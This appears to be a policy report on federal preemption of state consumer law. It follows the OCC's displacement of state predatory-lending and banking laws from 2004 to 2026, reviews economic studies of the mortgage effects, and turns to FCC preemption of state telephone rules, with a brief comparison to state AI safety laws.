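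GAO could not isolate the effect that the OCC's exemptions from state law had on banks' choice of charter. Banks also choose a charter because of their size, their acquisitions or a good relationship with a regulator. Officials at one large bank told GAO that they had converted because a merger had left them with both kinds of charter. JPMorgan Chase fits that description, since it merged with Bank One, a national bank, in 2004. But it had sought to avoid varying state rules before the merger. In September 2003, it applied to the OTS for a federal thrift charter covering more than 300 consumer credit offices, so that they could operate under "a single national standard".

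The OCC could also have survived the loss of a large bank, because it had a reserve equal to 49 per cent of its annual budget in late 2005. The fees gave it a reason to favour preemption, but its lawyers had been defending preemption since at least the 1983 case, long before these conversions.

Wilmarth worried most about what would happen to state regulation if the big banks left the state system. State-chartered thrifts held about 40 per cent of their industry's assets in 1975 but less than 3 per cent of its deposits by 2003, while state banks' share of the banking industry stayed roughly the same. He thought the thrifts' decline was most likely due to federal thrift regulators, who had aggressively displaced state law from the late 1970s. Hundreds of thrifts also failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, but he found that federal thrifts had failed roughly in proportion to their numbers, so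 failures alone could not explain why the state system shrank. He argued that if state banking shrank in the same way, the country would lose a place to test new ideas, since states had tried deposit insurance, adjustable-rate mortgages and bank branches before Congress adopted them.

### Who would protect borrowers?

The OCC's best argument was that banks now lent nationwide. About forty million Americans moved each year, and many expected to keep their bank. Six banks told the OCC they had spent about $44 million preparing for one California law that required a warning about minimum payments. Another bank needed 250 days of programming to adapt one computer system to new lending laws in three states and the District of Columbia. Banks sometimes obeyed state laws they believed were invalid to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity.

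The OCC also replaced part of the state protection it removed with standards of its own. In February 2003 it had told national banks how to avoid abusive lending in their own loans and in loans they bought from brokers. The 2004 rule then barred them from unfair or deceptive practices and from making consumer loans based mainly on the collateral's foreclosure value, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Hawke called the OCC's approach "a better way to combat abusive lending practices" in a statement from the OCC (2003).

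These standards were much less specific than Georgia's, which specified in advance the terms lenders could not use. If the homeowner in the example had enough income or other resources to repay her $100,000, the OCC's main rule would not have stopped the loan. An examiner could still have objected, because the OCC considered equity stripping and pointless refinancing generally unfair or deceptive. But the OCC admitted that it had no legal power to ban these practices by rule, so it had to find and prove each case.

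The OCC replied that national banks were rarely the culprits. The attorneys general of all fifty states had conceded that most complaints and enforcement actions over mortgages did not involve banks. They added that most major subprime lenders now belonged to the same corporate groups as banks, although usually not as subsidiaries of the banks. Their concession only partly helps the OCC, because if national banks seldom made high-cost loans, Georgia's restrictions on such loans should have cost them little, at least once the state had limited investors' liability.

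The OCC took few public enforcement actions against abusive lending. Wilmarth counted seven over abusive or predatory lending between June 2000 and April 2004, all against credit card banks or small community banks. In the largest, Providian National Bank had to pay customers more than $300 million, although a California prosecutor had started the investigation. In November 2003 the OCC brought the first case in which a federal regulator attacked the terms of a loan as unfair, against Clear Lake National Bank in Texas, which agreed to pay a little over $100,000 to about thirty borrowers with abusive home equity loans. Wilmarth also searched the OCC's database for the previous ten years and found no public order against any of the nine largest national banks for breaking a consumer protection law.

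In 2003 alone, state banking agencies carried out more than 20,000 investigations into abusive lending and took more than 4,000 enforcement actions. Comparing these figures with the OCC's is not entirely fair, because the states also policed thousands of brokers and nonbank lenders. The OCC had about 1,800 examiners for about 2,100 banks, and an examiner can often get a bank to change a practice without a public order. Wilmarth was also not a neutral observer, since he had advised state bank regulators for more than twenty years and was representing state officials in related lawsuits.

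The OCC also went to court on the banks' side, which private supervision can't explain. Fleet, a large national bank, raised interest rates on credit cards it had advertised as having a "fixed" rate. The OCC suggested that customers who complained hire their own lawyers. When one of them sued, the OCC filed briefs supporting Fleet, but an appeals court let her case proceed. In another case, Minnesota sued Fleet's mortgage subsidiary for selling confidential customer data to telemarketers. The OCC supported Fleet's attempt to have the case dismissed, while the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, supported Minnesota.

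The rules also affected disputes that never reached a court. Most of the state officials GAO interviewed thought the rules had limited what they could do for consumers and had made national banks less cooperative about complaints. Others still had good relations with the banks. GAO visited or telephoned officials in only six states, which it chose partly because of their interest in the issue.

### Supervising a bank and suing it

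In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for non-public information about their lending. He wanted to know whether they had broken the state's laws against discrimination in lending. He made the request "in lieu of subpoena", meaning he could subpoena the records if the banks refused.

The OCC sued Spitzer in federal court in Manhattan, and so did the Clearing House Association, a trade group for large banks. The OCC argued that only it could enforce a state law against a national bank, even if the law was valid and applied to the bank. It was in a stronger position than the Atomic Energy Commission had been in Minnesota, because it could bring its own case without waiting for a company to sue. The trial court ruled for the OCC and barred the attorney general from demanding records from the banks or suing them over their lending. An appeals court affirmed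 in 2007.

The OCC's position won at the Supreme Court that same year in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*. Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina company, had registered with Michigan as a mortgage lender. It gave up the registration after becoming an operating subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank, and Michigan's financial regulator, Linda Watters, told the company it could no longer lend there. Everyone agreed that Michigan could not license or inspect the bank itself. Justice Ginsburg, writing for five justices, concluded that the same was true when the bank made its loans through a subsidiary, because the National Bank Act protects the bank's power to lend, however the bank organises its business.

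Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia. He argued that Congress had never exempted these state-chartered companies from state law, and that the OCC could not do so itself. The majority avoided deciding how much deference the OCC's rule deserved by basing its ruling on the statute itself.

The New York dispute reached the Supreme Court two years later as *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), named for Andrew Cuomo, who had succeeded Spitzer. This time the Court ruled mostly for the state, 5 to 4. Justice Scalia based the majority opinion on the difference between supervising a bank and enforcing the law against it.

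Scalia explained that a supervisor can inspect a corporation's books at any time and for any reason. When Congress passed the National Bank Act in 1864, lawyers called this kind of control "visitation." Kings had held it over corporations, and the church over its institutions. An attorney general who sues, however, must file a complaint, persuade a judge not to dismiss it, and follow the court's rules on which documents he can obtain. The judge can also punish him for a frivolous case. Scalia concluded that Congress had reserved supervision for the OCC but had left states free to enforce their valid laws in court.

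Justice Scalia called the OCC's alternative "bizarre" because states would keep laws that they had no power to enforce. The Court was still applying Chevron, so the OCC needed only a reasonable reading of the statute. Scalia accepted that the term "visitorial powers" was somewhat ambiguous, but not ambiguous enough to cover an ordinary lawsuit. Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the OCC's interpretation was reasonable.

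The Court still barred New York's attorney general from issuing subpoenas to national banks on his own authority, because demanding a bank's records in that way was supervision. A state therefore needs enough evidence to start a lawsuit before it can see the bank's files. This is a serious obstacle in discrimination cases, where those files contain much of the evidence. *Cuomo* also left the other 2004 rule in place, so although Georgia could now sue a national bank for breaking a state law that applied to it, the Georgia Fair Lending Act still did not apply to national banks.

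## What federal preemption did to mortgage lending

When the OCC's rules took effect on 12 February 2004, national banks became exempt from strict state mortgage laws that independent mortgage companies in the same town still had to obey. By the start of 2007, twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws against predatory lending, and the rest had weak ones or none. Economists could therefore compare exempt lenders with non-exempt ones, both in states where the exemption mattered and in states where it didn't, which gave them better evidence than most preemption disputes provide.

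### Separating the rules from the boom

Lending standards were falling across the country in 2004, so a rise in defaults at national banks alone would be weak evidence that preemption caused it. Economists address this problem with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. The invented figures below show defaults per hundred loans.

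| | Before 2004 | After 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict state law: national banks | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Strict state law: independent companies | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| No state law: national banks | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| No state law: independent companies | 14 | 17 | +3 |

In the state with a strict law, defaults rose by six at the banks and three at the independent companies, a difference of three. In the other state, where there was no law for the OCC to displace, defaults rose by one more at the banks than at the independents. Something other than the exemption must have caused that extra rise, and it was probably at work in both states. Subtracting one from three gives an estimated effect of two for the exemption. Economists call this calculation a triple difference.

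This answer is right only if, without the OCC's rules, the gap between banks and independents would have changed equally in both states. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before 2004.

### Defaults rose for one type of loan

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), the report behind their 2012 journal article, covers 1.07 million thirty-year mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. All were subprime or Alt-A loans that lenders had sold into pools for investors. Alt-A borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income. The researchers counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least ninety days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. About 23 per cent of the loans defaulted.

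The study compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, adjusting for credit scores, home equity, local house prices and unemployment. It left out federal thrifts, which had been exempt since 1996, and state-chartered banks, partly because clauses like Georgia's had exempted an unknown number of them too.

The table shows how the odds of default changed at national banks relative to independent companies, in states with strong laws. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default.

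| Type of loan | Share of sample | Loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 31% | +1% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 38% | −23% | −31% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that preemption had made national banks' loans riskier, mainly in refinancing, where state laws were generally strictest. The OCC's *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010) objected that only one of the four categories clearly showed the effect. The objection is fair, because weak state laws on home purchases could explain a result near zero, but not one of minus 31 per cent. Before adjustment, the default rate on adjustable-rate purchase loans in these states rose from 28 to 37 per cent at the independents and fell from 25 to 21 per cent at the banks.

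Even the 20 per cent increase depends on how one measures risk. Before any adjustment, the default rate on fixed-rate refinancing rose from 2.8 to 8.7 per cent at the banks and from 8.7 to 14.4 per cent at the independents. The rises are almost equal in percentage points, but the banks' rate tripled while the independents' rate grew by two-thirds. Ding and colleagues compared ratios, so they counted this as a much larger deterioration at the banks. They also gave no margin of error for the 20 per cent figure, and their data covered only loans still outstanding in December 2006, which excluded loans that had already ended in repayment or foreclosure.

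The direct effect was small. If national banks had the same share of lending in every state, they made roughly 46,000 of the study's fixed-rate refinancing loans in states with strong laws. Raising the odds of default on those loans by 20 per cent would add about 600 defaults, out of some 246,000 defaults in the whole sample. If preemption did serious damage, most of it must have been indirect.

### More lending, then a deeper bust

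One such route is house prices. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) studied whole counties instead of individual loans. In 2003 national banks made anywhere from 5 to 88 per cent of a county's home purchase loans, so the OCC's rules mattered far more in some counties than in others. The paper used a triple difference, comparing counties with many and few national bank loans, in states with and without strong laws, before and after the rules.

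In states with strong laws, the preemption rules raised annual lending between 2004 and 2006 by about 11 per cent in the tenth of counties where national banks were most prominent, relative to the tenth where they were least prominent. House prices in the first group grew about 3.3 percentage points faster each year, and employment in businesses that depend on local customers, such as shops and restaurants, was about 2.2 per cent higher.

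Several checks support these results. The counties had followed parallel trends before 2004, and Di Maggio and Kermani found no comparable change in states without strong laws. The effects on lending and house prices were only slightly smaller in neighbourhoods within ten miles of a border between a state with a strong law and one without.

During the boom, the extra lending lowered the share of seriously late loans by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of only 1.25 per cent. Between 2008 and 2010 it raised that share by about 1.5 points, from 4.8 per cent. Di Maggio and Kermani argue that easy credit and rising prices helped struggling borrowers avoid falling behind until prices fell, and then left them with more debt. They acknowledged that their evidence for the bust is weaker. They could show that the counties with the biggest booms suffered most, but they had no new rule that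 would let them test whether the booms were the cause.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A draft of *Credit Induced Boom and Bust* put the increase in lending at 18 per cent and the associated rise in house prices at 19 per cent. The published estimates imply that prices rose about 10 per cent over three years.

Di Maggio and Kermani also calculated that easier credit explained between 17 and 30 per cent of the national boom and bust in house prices. Not all of this effect was due to the OCC, because the calculation applied the county results to the overall growth of subprime and Alt-A lending, and much of that growth came from lenders and states that the OCC's rules did not affect.

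### Competitors took more risks too

State laws commonly restricted prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and so make it expensive to get out of a bad one. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, a 2015 draft paper by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, found that national banks in states with strong laws became about 14 per cent more likely than other lenders to include these penalties in their loans. About 30 per cent of the loans in the paper's data had one. The banks also began lending to riskier customers, with credit scores about 40 points lower on average.

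Where state law forbade competitors to copy the penalties, they offered other risky features that the law allowed. After the OCC acted, they became 7 per cent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 per cent more likely to make loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal. These changes appeared only in counties where national banks had a large share of the market. The competitors' loans in those counties also became 3.5 per cent more likely to default.

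The journal version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), has the same two central findings. National banks made more loans with prepayment penalties, and their competitors made more loans with deferred repayment. The paper adds that competitors attracted borrowers to these deferred-repayment loans with low introductory "teaser" rates.

New Century, a large subprime lender under state supervision, warned investors in its 2004 annual report that it might lose customers to national banks because the OCC had exempted those banks from state laws.

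The competitors' response also complicates Ding and colleagues' study of defaults, which used independent companies to represent what would have happened without preemption. If preemption led those companies to make riskier loans, the comparison understates preemption's effect. This might partly explain the odd result for adjustable-rate purchase loans, although independent companies had other reasons to lower their standards, including easy access to investors' money.

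Acolin, An and Wachter (2022), in *Lending competition, regulation, and nontraditional mortgages*, also linked the early spread of loans with unusual terms to competition among lenders, and the later spread to the growth of nonbank lenders. In a working paper on the same subject, they found that state laws restrained such loans less where lenders faced more competition.

### Most bad loans came from other lenders

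The OCC's best defence was that national banks made few subprime loans. It examined about 4.9 million subprime and Alt-A loans from 2005 to 2007 and identified each lender's supervisor. National banks and their subsidiaries made 12.1 per cent of these loans and 10.6 per cent of the subprime ones, although they made nearly 30 per cent of all mortgages. Lenders supervised only by the states made 57.1 per cent of the subprime and Alt-A loans and 63.6 per cent of the subprime ones. According to Medill (2010), John Dugan, who succeeded John Hawke as Comptroller, called similar figures "hard facts" that disproved the claim that preemption had caused the crisis.

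The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* argued the opposite. The group, which campaigns against abusive lending, calculated that national banks' share of the subprime market rose from 9 to 20 per cent between 2004 and 2007 in the states with stricter laws. Part of that rise is misleading, because many independent lenders collapsed in 2007, so banks' share of high-priced lending could grow even as they made fewer such loans.

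Critics also argued that subprime lenders sold themselves to national banks to escape state regulation. The American Banker opinion article *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis* cited the sale of Ameriquest's operations to Citigroup as an example. But the OCC dated that sale to August 2007, after the worst loans had been made.

The OCC's record also had flaws. Until late 2006, it supervised First Franklin, the subprime lender whose parent had asked for the Georgia exemption. First Franklin had 8,037 foreclosures in the ten worst-hit metropolitan areas, the seventh most of any lender. New Century had the most, with 14,120. National banks' Alt-A loans performed much better than average, but 25.9 per cent of their subprime loans entered foreclosure, close to the 26.7 per cent for the whole market. Large national banks also helped to fund subprime companies' loans. At the end of 2006, they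 had promised these companies up to $32.9 billion in credit.

These figures rule out preemption as the cause of the 2008 crisis, but it could still have had an effect. A lender with a small share of the market can make worse loans than it would have made under state law, and can push its competitors to do the same. The states also have to explain why many loans from independent companies, which made most of the subprime loans, failed even where strong state laws still applied.

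### Did state laws keep people from borrowing?

Several studies found that state laws reduced subprime lending, as opponents had predicted. Di Maggio and Kermani describe two of them. Elliehausen and colleagues examined eight large lenders' records from 1999 to 2004 and found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. Ho and Pennington-Cross compared neighbouring counties across state borders and found that stricter laws led to fewer applications and loans.

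Harvey and Nigro found that nonbank lenders' subprime lending in North Carolina fell relative to other states after the state's 1999 law, while banks' subprime lending held steady. Another group of researchers suspected that banks kept making these loans partly because they expected federal regulators to eventually exempt them from the law.

Di Maggio and Kermani's results also support the conclusion that the state laws had been holding back lending, since lending jumped when the OCC lifted those laws. Some of the lost loans would have helped people buy homes they could afford and others would have ended in foreclosure, so losing them was harmful in some cases and beneficial in others. None of these studies measured the home equity that pointless refinancing drained from borrowers who never missed a payment.

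### What might apply to other industries

Two of the findings don't depend on anything specific to mortgages. Exempt firms sold more of what state law had restricted, and competitors without the exemption took more risks where state law still allowed it. Both effects should be strongest where the state's rule was strict and the exempt firms had a large share of the market.

The effects on house prices and jobs probably would not carry over to AI. More lending pushed up house prices, and higher prices let people borrow more against their homes, which hid bad loans for years. Lenders could also sell risky mortgages to investors, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers repaid. A firm that must pay for the harm its product causes has more reason to be careful, even without a state regulator.

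Mortgages were also unusually easy to study. The OCC exempted only some lenders, federal law made most lenders report their loans, and defaults were common enough to count. If Congress displaced state AI safety laws for every developer at once, researchers would have no comparison group of developers still under those laws. Serious AI accidents may also be far rarer than mortgage defaults. If researchers then found no harm, that would be only weak evidence that the state laws had not been useful.

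## Congress limits the Comptroller and the limits are tested, 2010 to 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main federal law passed in response to the financial crisis, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and made the OCC the supervisor of federal thrifts. It also added 12 U.S.C. 25b, which restricts when and how the OCC can override state consumer laws. The OCC kept the power to preempt those laws, so the section is a test of whether a statute can restrain an agency that uses such a power too readily.

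### What the statute requires

Section 25b applies to "state consumer financial laws", which directly and specifically regulate the terms of a consumer's loan, account or other financial transaction. A national bank can disregard such a law only if the law discriminates against national banks, a federal statute outside the National Bank Act overrides it, or it "prevents or significantly interferes with" the bank's powers. The last condition is the *Barnett* test, which Congress restored to replace the OCC's "obstruct, impair, or condition" test. Section 25b also governs how the OCC applies the *Barnett* test and how far an exemption can reach.

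| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case decisions | The OCC must examine a particular state's law. It can extend the decision to other states' laws with "substantively equivalent terms" after consulting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that Dodd-Frank created |
| Who decides | The Comptroller, who cannot delegate the decision |
| Evidence | "Substantial evidence" on the record must support the finding |
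| Deference | Courts weigh the OCC's decision by its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency, much as under *Skidmore* |
| Review | The OCC must reconsider each decision at least every five years, with public comment |
| Field preemption | The National Bank Act does not occupy the field in any area of state law |
| Subsidiaries | A bank's subsidiaries, affiliates and agents get no exemption, which reverses *Watters* |
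| State lawsuits | Attorneys general can sue national banks under state laws that apply to them, as *Cuomo* allowed |

Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS and made federal thrifts follow the same preemption rules as national banks, ending the agency's claim that federal law occupied the whole field of thrift lending. It also let state attorneys general sue national banks for breaking the CFPB's regulations.

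### What the OCC kept in 2011

In July 2011 the OCC revised its rules to withdraw the exemption for subsidiaries, follow *Cuomo* on visitorial powers, and delete the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition". But it kept its 2004 lists of the lending and deposit laws that national banks could ignore, because it had concluded that those laws also failed the *Barnett* test. In the OCC's view, Georgia's ban on large final mortgage payments still did not apply to national banks.

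The Treasury Department's general counsel, George Madison, had objected to the draft in a public letter that June. The OCC is a Treasury bureau, but federal law prevents the Treasury secretary from blocking its rules. Madison argued that the draft was not centred on the words "prevents or significantly interferes", treated decisions made under the deleted wording as still valid, and could be read to displace whole categories of state law when Congress had asked for case-by-case decisions. In the final rule, the OCC conceded only that a precedent resting solely on the deleted words would need to be reconsidered.

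The OCC argued that Congress had adopted the existing *Barnett* standard, not a stricter one, and the Supreme Court later agreed. But the Court also made clear that applying *Barnett* required more than showing that a state law limited a bank's choices.

### An $80 dispute over mortgage escrow

Many mortgage lenders collect money each month for the borrower's property tax and insurance and hold it in an escrow account until the bills are due. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2 per cent interest on these accounts, or about $80 a year on an average balance of $4,000. Bank of America paid Alex Cantero no interest, and he sued. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for the bank because the state law "would exert control over" a federal power, regardless of how much interest the law required.

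In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), all nine justices rejected the test, which would have displaced nearly every state law regulating national banks. They told lower courts to make "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" and to compare the state law with the laws in earlier cases.

In earlier cases, states had lost when Florida banned insurance sales by banks, when New York banned the word "savings" in their advertising, when California limited lenders' right to demand full repayment after a home was sold, and when California used an unusual procedure to take dormant deposits. States had won with an ordinary abandoned-deposit law, a tax, and a general law on property transfers by insolvent debtors. Paying $80 is much less drastic than giving up a line of business, but a minimum interest rate controls a bank's prices, which the advertising law didn't. The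 justices left the lower courts to make the comparison and to decide how much weight the OCC's own preemption rules deserved.

The appeals courts then disagreed. In September 2025 the First Circuit ruled for a borrower under Rhode Island's escrow law. The Ninth Circuit stood by its 2018 decision in favor of California's law, which gave the OCC's retained rules little weight. The judges stressed that they could not overrule that decision and were not endorsing it. In dissent, Judge Nelson wrote that New York's old advertising ban "pales in comparison" to a law that sets a bank's prices. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit then refused to rehear the case.

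On 5 May 2026 the Second Circuit again ruled for Bank of America. The majority reasoned that New York's law restricted pricing and targeted banking, unlike the general laws that had survived earlier challenges. Judge Pérez dissented, arguing that almost every state law reduces a bank's flexibility, so treating any such loss as serious interference would revive the test the Supreme Court had rejected.

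The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Rhode Island case on 20 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Rule on Interest-on-Escrow Preemption* (2026). The Second Circuit's ruling then created a direct conflict between appeals courts, and the New York borrowers and Flagstar, the bank in the California case, asked the justices to resolve it. In October the Court asked the Trump administration for its views before deciding whether to take the cases, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*.

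### The OCC writes a rule on escrow

The OCC acted without waiting for the courts. In August 2025 the Justice Department and the White House's National Economic Council asked the public to identify state laws that harmed the national economy. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, both named the escrow laws. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) cited their comments and described the agency as "well positioned to support the Administration's preemption efforts".

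The OCC proposed two rules on 30 December 2025 and adopted them on 15 May 2026. The Escrow Powers Rule lets each bank decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts, and how much. In the accompanying preemption determination, the OCC concludes that New York's law and those of eleven other states and two territories conflict with that freedom.

The OCC modelled this approach on *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982). A federal rule had let a thrift demand full repayment of a mortgage "at its option" when the home was sold, and California had taken that option away. The Supreme Court held that the federal rule overrode California's.

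Opponents pointed to another part of Dodd-Frank, which requires lenders to pay interest on some mandatory escrow accounts where state or federal law provides for it. They argued that Congress was unlikely to have written this if it thought such state laws seriously interfered with banks. The OCC replied that the provision covers many kinds of lender, so its mention of state law could apply only to lenders that states regulate. The reply is plausible, but the provision makes no exception for national banks.

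Ten states sued the OCC over the rules in August 2026 (Finkelstein 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). The OCC asked the federal court in Portland, Oregon, to dismiss the case or move it elsewhere. The states were opposing that request in October (Law360, *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*).

### Illinois and the fee on a restaurant tip

When a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays an interchange fee to the bank that issued the card, and usually passes the cost on to the merchant. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set the rates. In 2024 Illinois passed the Interchange Fee Prohibition Act, becoming the first state to ban the fee on the tax and tip portions of a bill. At a rate of 2 per cent, the fee on a $100 meal with $10 in tax and a $20 tip would be $2.60 without the law and $2.00 with it. The law also restricts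 how companies can use card transaction data.

Bankers' groups sued that August. In October, while Joe Biden was still president, the OCC filed a friend-of-the-court brief that called the Act "ill-conceived, highly unusual, and largely unworkable" (quoted in Latham & Watkins, *Federal Court Partially Upholds Illinois Law Limiting Interchange Fees*, 2026). The OCC was therefore willing to side with banks against a state law before the Trump administration's campaign began.

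On 10 February 2026, Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the federal district court in Chicago blocked the data restriction but upheld the fee limit. The banks had relied mainly on an OCC rule that let each national bank charge its customers fees and set the amounts itself. Kendall found that the rule did not protect interchange fees, because the card networks set them.

The OCC rewrote that rule on 24 April, while the case was on appeal. The new version covers fees that banks obtain "directly or indirectly", including through payment networks, and no longer refers to a bank's customers. The OCC (2026) described this as clarifying a longstanding power. On the same day it issued an order declaring that federal law preempted the Illinois Act. The OCC issued the rule and the order without first taking public comment, and both were to take effect on 30 June, one day before the Act. The Seventh Circuit,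 the federal appeals court for Illinois, sent the case back to Kendall to consider the new rule and the order.

Her second ruling, on 1 June, was *Illinois Bankers Association v. Raoul* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The OCC argued that its order had left the court with nothing to decide. Kendall disagreed. She found the order unpersuasive because the OCC had explained why it was convenient for networks to set fees but not why this was critical to the banks' powers. She was also unconvinced by the emergency the OCC had claimed in order to skip public comment, since it had acted two years after Illinois passed the law.

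The banks won anyway. Kendall had written in February that the OCC's rule was not meant to protect fees set by a third party, but she now found that protecting such fees was "very clearly what the new iteration of the rule sets out to do". National banks now had an express power to let networks set their fees, and the Illinois limit interfered with that power. She permanently barred the state from enforcing the limit against national banks, federal thrifts, many out-of-state banks and the card networks.

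Illinois lawmakers voted to delay the Act until 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Expands Injunction Against Illinois Interchange Fee Law Following OCC Action* (2026). Both sides appealed Kendall's ruling, and the news aggregator AiSeek (2026) reported in November that the appeals court would hear argument in late January. Eleven other states had begun pursuing similar bans by the time of her ruling, and Colorado's legislature had tried to draft its version so that it fell outside the OCC's jurisdiction.

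### Which limits made a difference

The limits on subsidiaries and field preemption changed the OCC's conduct without a court order. The agency gave up its exemption for subsidiaries in 2011 and now defends each action as conflict preemption. The clause on state lawsuits also worked, in that the OCC accepted *Cuomo* in its rules. But the clause helps states less whenever the OCC adds to the state laws that national banks can ignore. The Illinois case exposed a gap in the limit on subsidiaries. Kendall found it "counterintuitive" that Congress would allow protection for Visa but deny it to a bank's own subsidiary, yet she concluded the card networks were too independent to count as the banks' agents.

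It is harder to tell whether the case-by-case requirement has limited the OCC. The OCC appears to have made no formal determination under section 25b before the escrow and Illinois disputes. The new procedure may have deterred it, or the 2004 lists may have left it with little need for new decisions. When it acted on escrow, it covered fourteen laws at once. The statute allows this if the laws are equivalent. The OCC treated them as equivalent because each reduced banks' discretion, though their details varied. The CFPB, whose director the president also appoints, agreed with the OCC.

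The OCC has largely avoided the evidence requirement by treating preemption as a question of law. It relied on no studies or data for the escrow determination. The Second Circuit gave this approach some support when it noted that the Supreme Court's banking cases had not depended on evidence of a law's real-world effects. But if legal argument is always enough, it is hard to see why Congress required "substantial evidence", which Kendall thought the Illinois order lacked.

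She also noticed that a deputy had signed the order, although the statute reserves the decision for the Comptroller. She gave the order little weight partly because of these two flaws, but she did not strike it down, partly because the OCC was not a party to the case. The review requirement has had even less effect. The OCC has applied it only to new determinations, so it has not covered the 2004 lists, and the first review of the escrow decision is not due until 2031.

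Banks and the OCC argue that Congress didn't mean to discourage preemption generally. Congress could have made national banks obey every state consumer law, but it kept *Barnett* and expressly recognised the OCC's power to apply it. They also argue that complying with many different state pricing rules is expensive and defeats the purpose of a national charter. Former Comptroller John Dugan warned in *The national bank charter is under assault across the country* (Dugan, 2026) that the system of parallel state and federal banks could start to crumble if states succeed. The statutory argument is sound, but it doesn't settle how much freedom counts as a federal "power", and the OCC's recent victories depend on defining that freedom broadly.

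Reduced deference, which only courts can enforce, has the same weakness. It applies when the OCC concludes that a state law is preempted, but section 25b doesn't change whatever deference courts give the OCC on other questions, such as what national banks are allowed to do. In Illinois, the court gave almost no weight to the order that declared the state law preempted and decided the case on the rule that redefined the banks' powers. The OCC had benefited from a similar distinction in *Smiley*, the 1996 case about the meaning of "interest".

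Kendall could not decide whether the OCC had followed proper procedure in writing the fee rule, because nobody in her case had brought that claim. Retail groups brought it on 12 November 2026, when they sued two federal regulators (Olander, 2026, *Retailers sue federal regulators in latest drama over Illinois’ credit card swipe*). In their case against the OCC, in federal court in Washington, they argue that the agency's "slapdash" effort exceeded its authority (Law360, *Merchants Sue OCC Over Push To Preempt Ill. Swipe-Fee Law*). Under *Loper Bright*, the judges must decide for themselves how far Congress let the OCC define the powers of the banks it supervises.

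## The Federal Communications Commission and state rules for broadband and telephones, 2004 to 2026

Congress limited the power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from the start, whereas it limited the OCC's power to preempt only after the OCC had used that power for years. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it authority over interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio. Section 152(b) of the Act denies the FCC jurisdiction over the charges, services and facilities of "intrastate communication service", which state utility commissions were already regulating.

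Telephone calls are easy to sort this way, but a telephone network is much harder to sort because the same wires and switches carry calls across the street and across the country. A state rule about the equipment therefore affects both kinds of call, and the FCC has often argued that this requires it to displace the state rule.

### Two sets of books for one telephone switch

In the early 1980s the FCC let telephone companies write off their equipment faster, because new technology was making it obsolete sooner. Faster write-offs raise the costs that regulators include in current bills. Many states kept slower schedules for local service, and in 1983 the FCC declared that the states had to follow its schedule.

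Suppose a switch costs $1 million and regulators assign a quarter of that cost to interstate calls. The FCC can have the company write off that $250,000 over ten years, at $25,000 a year, while the state has it write off the other $750,000 over twenty years, at $37,500 a year. The company can follow both schedules by keeping two sets of books for the same switch.

The Supreme Court ruled for the states by five votes to two in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had argued that slow write-offs would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. Justice Brennan answered that an agency cannot override a limit on its jurisdiction because it thinks its policy would work better without it. He wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone preempt" until Congress confers that power.

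A footnote distinguished earlier cases in which nobody could separate the interstate and intrastate parts of the matter. Under this "impossibility exception", the FCC can still displace a state rule if it is impossible or impracticable to regulate the local part of a service without affecting the interstate part, and if the state rule would interfere with federal objectives.

### Internet calls from anywhere

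Vonage sold telephone service over the internet. Its customers could plug their adapters into any broadband connection, so someone with a Minneapolis number could make calls from Paris. In 2003 Minnesota's utility commission ordered Vonage to get a state certificate, file its prices and meet the state's 911 requirements, as other telephone companies did. Vonage asked the FCC to intervene, and in November 2004 the FCC preempted Minnesota's order.

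The FCC reasoned that Vonage had no practical way of knowing where its customers were, so the company could not apply Minnesota's rules to calls within the state without also applying them to interstate calls. The Eighth Circuit upheld the FCC in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007), accepting that the agency could consider the expense of locating callers when deciding whether it was impracticable to separate in-state calls from interstate ones. The judges added that the ruling might need to be reconsidered if the technology changed.

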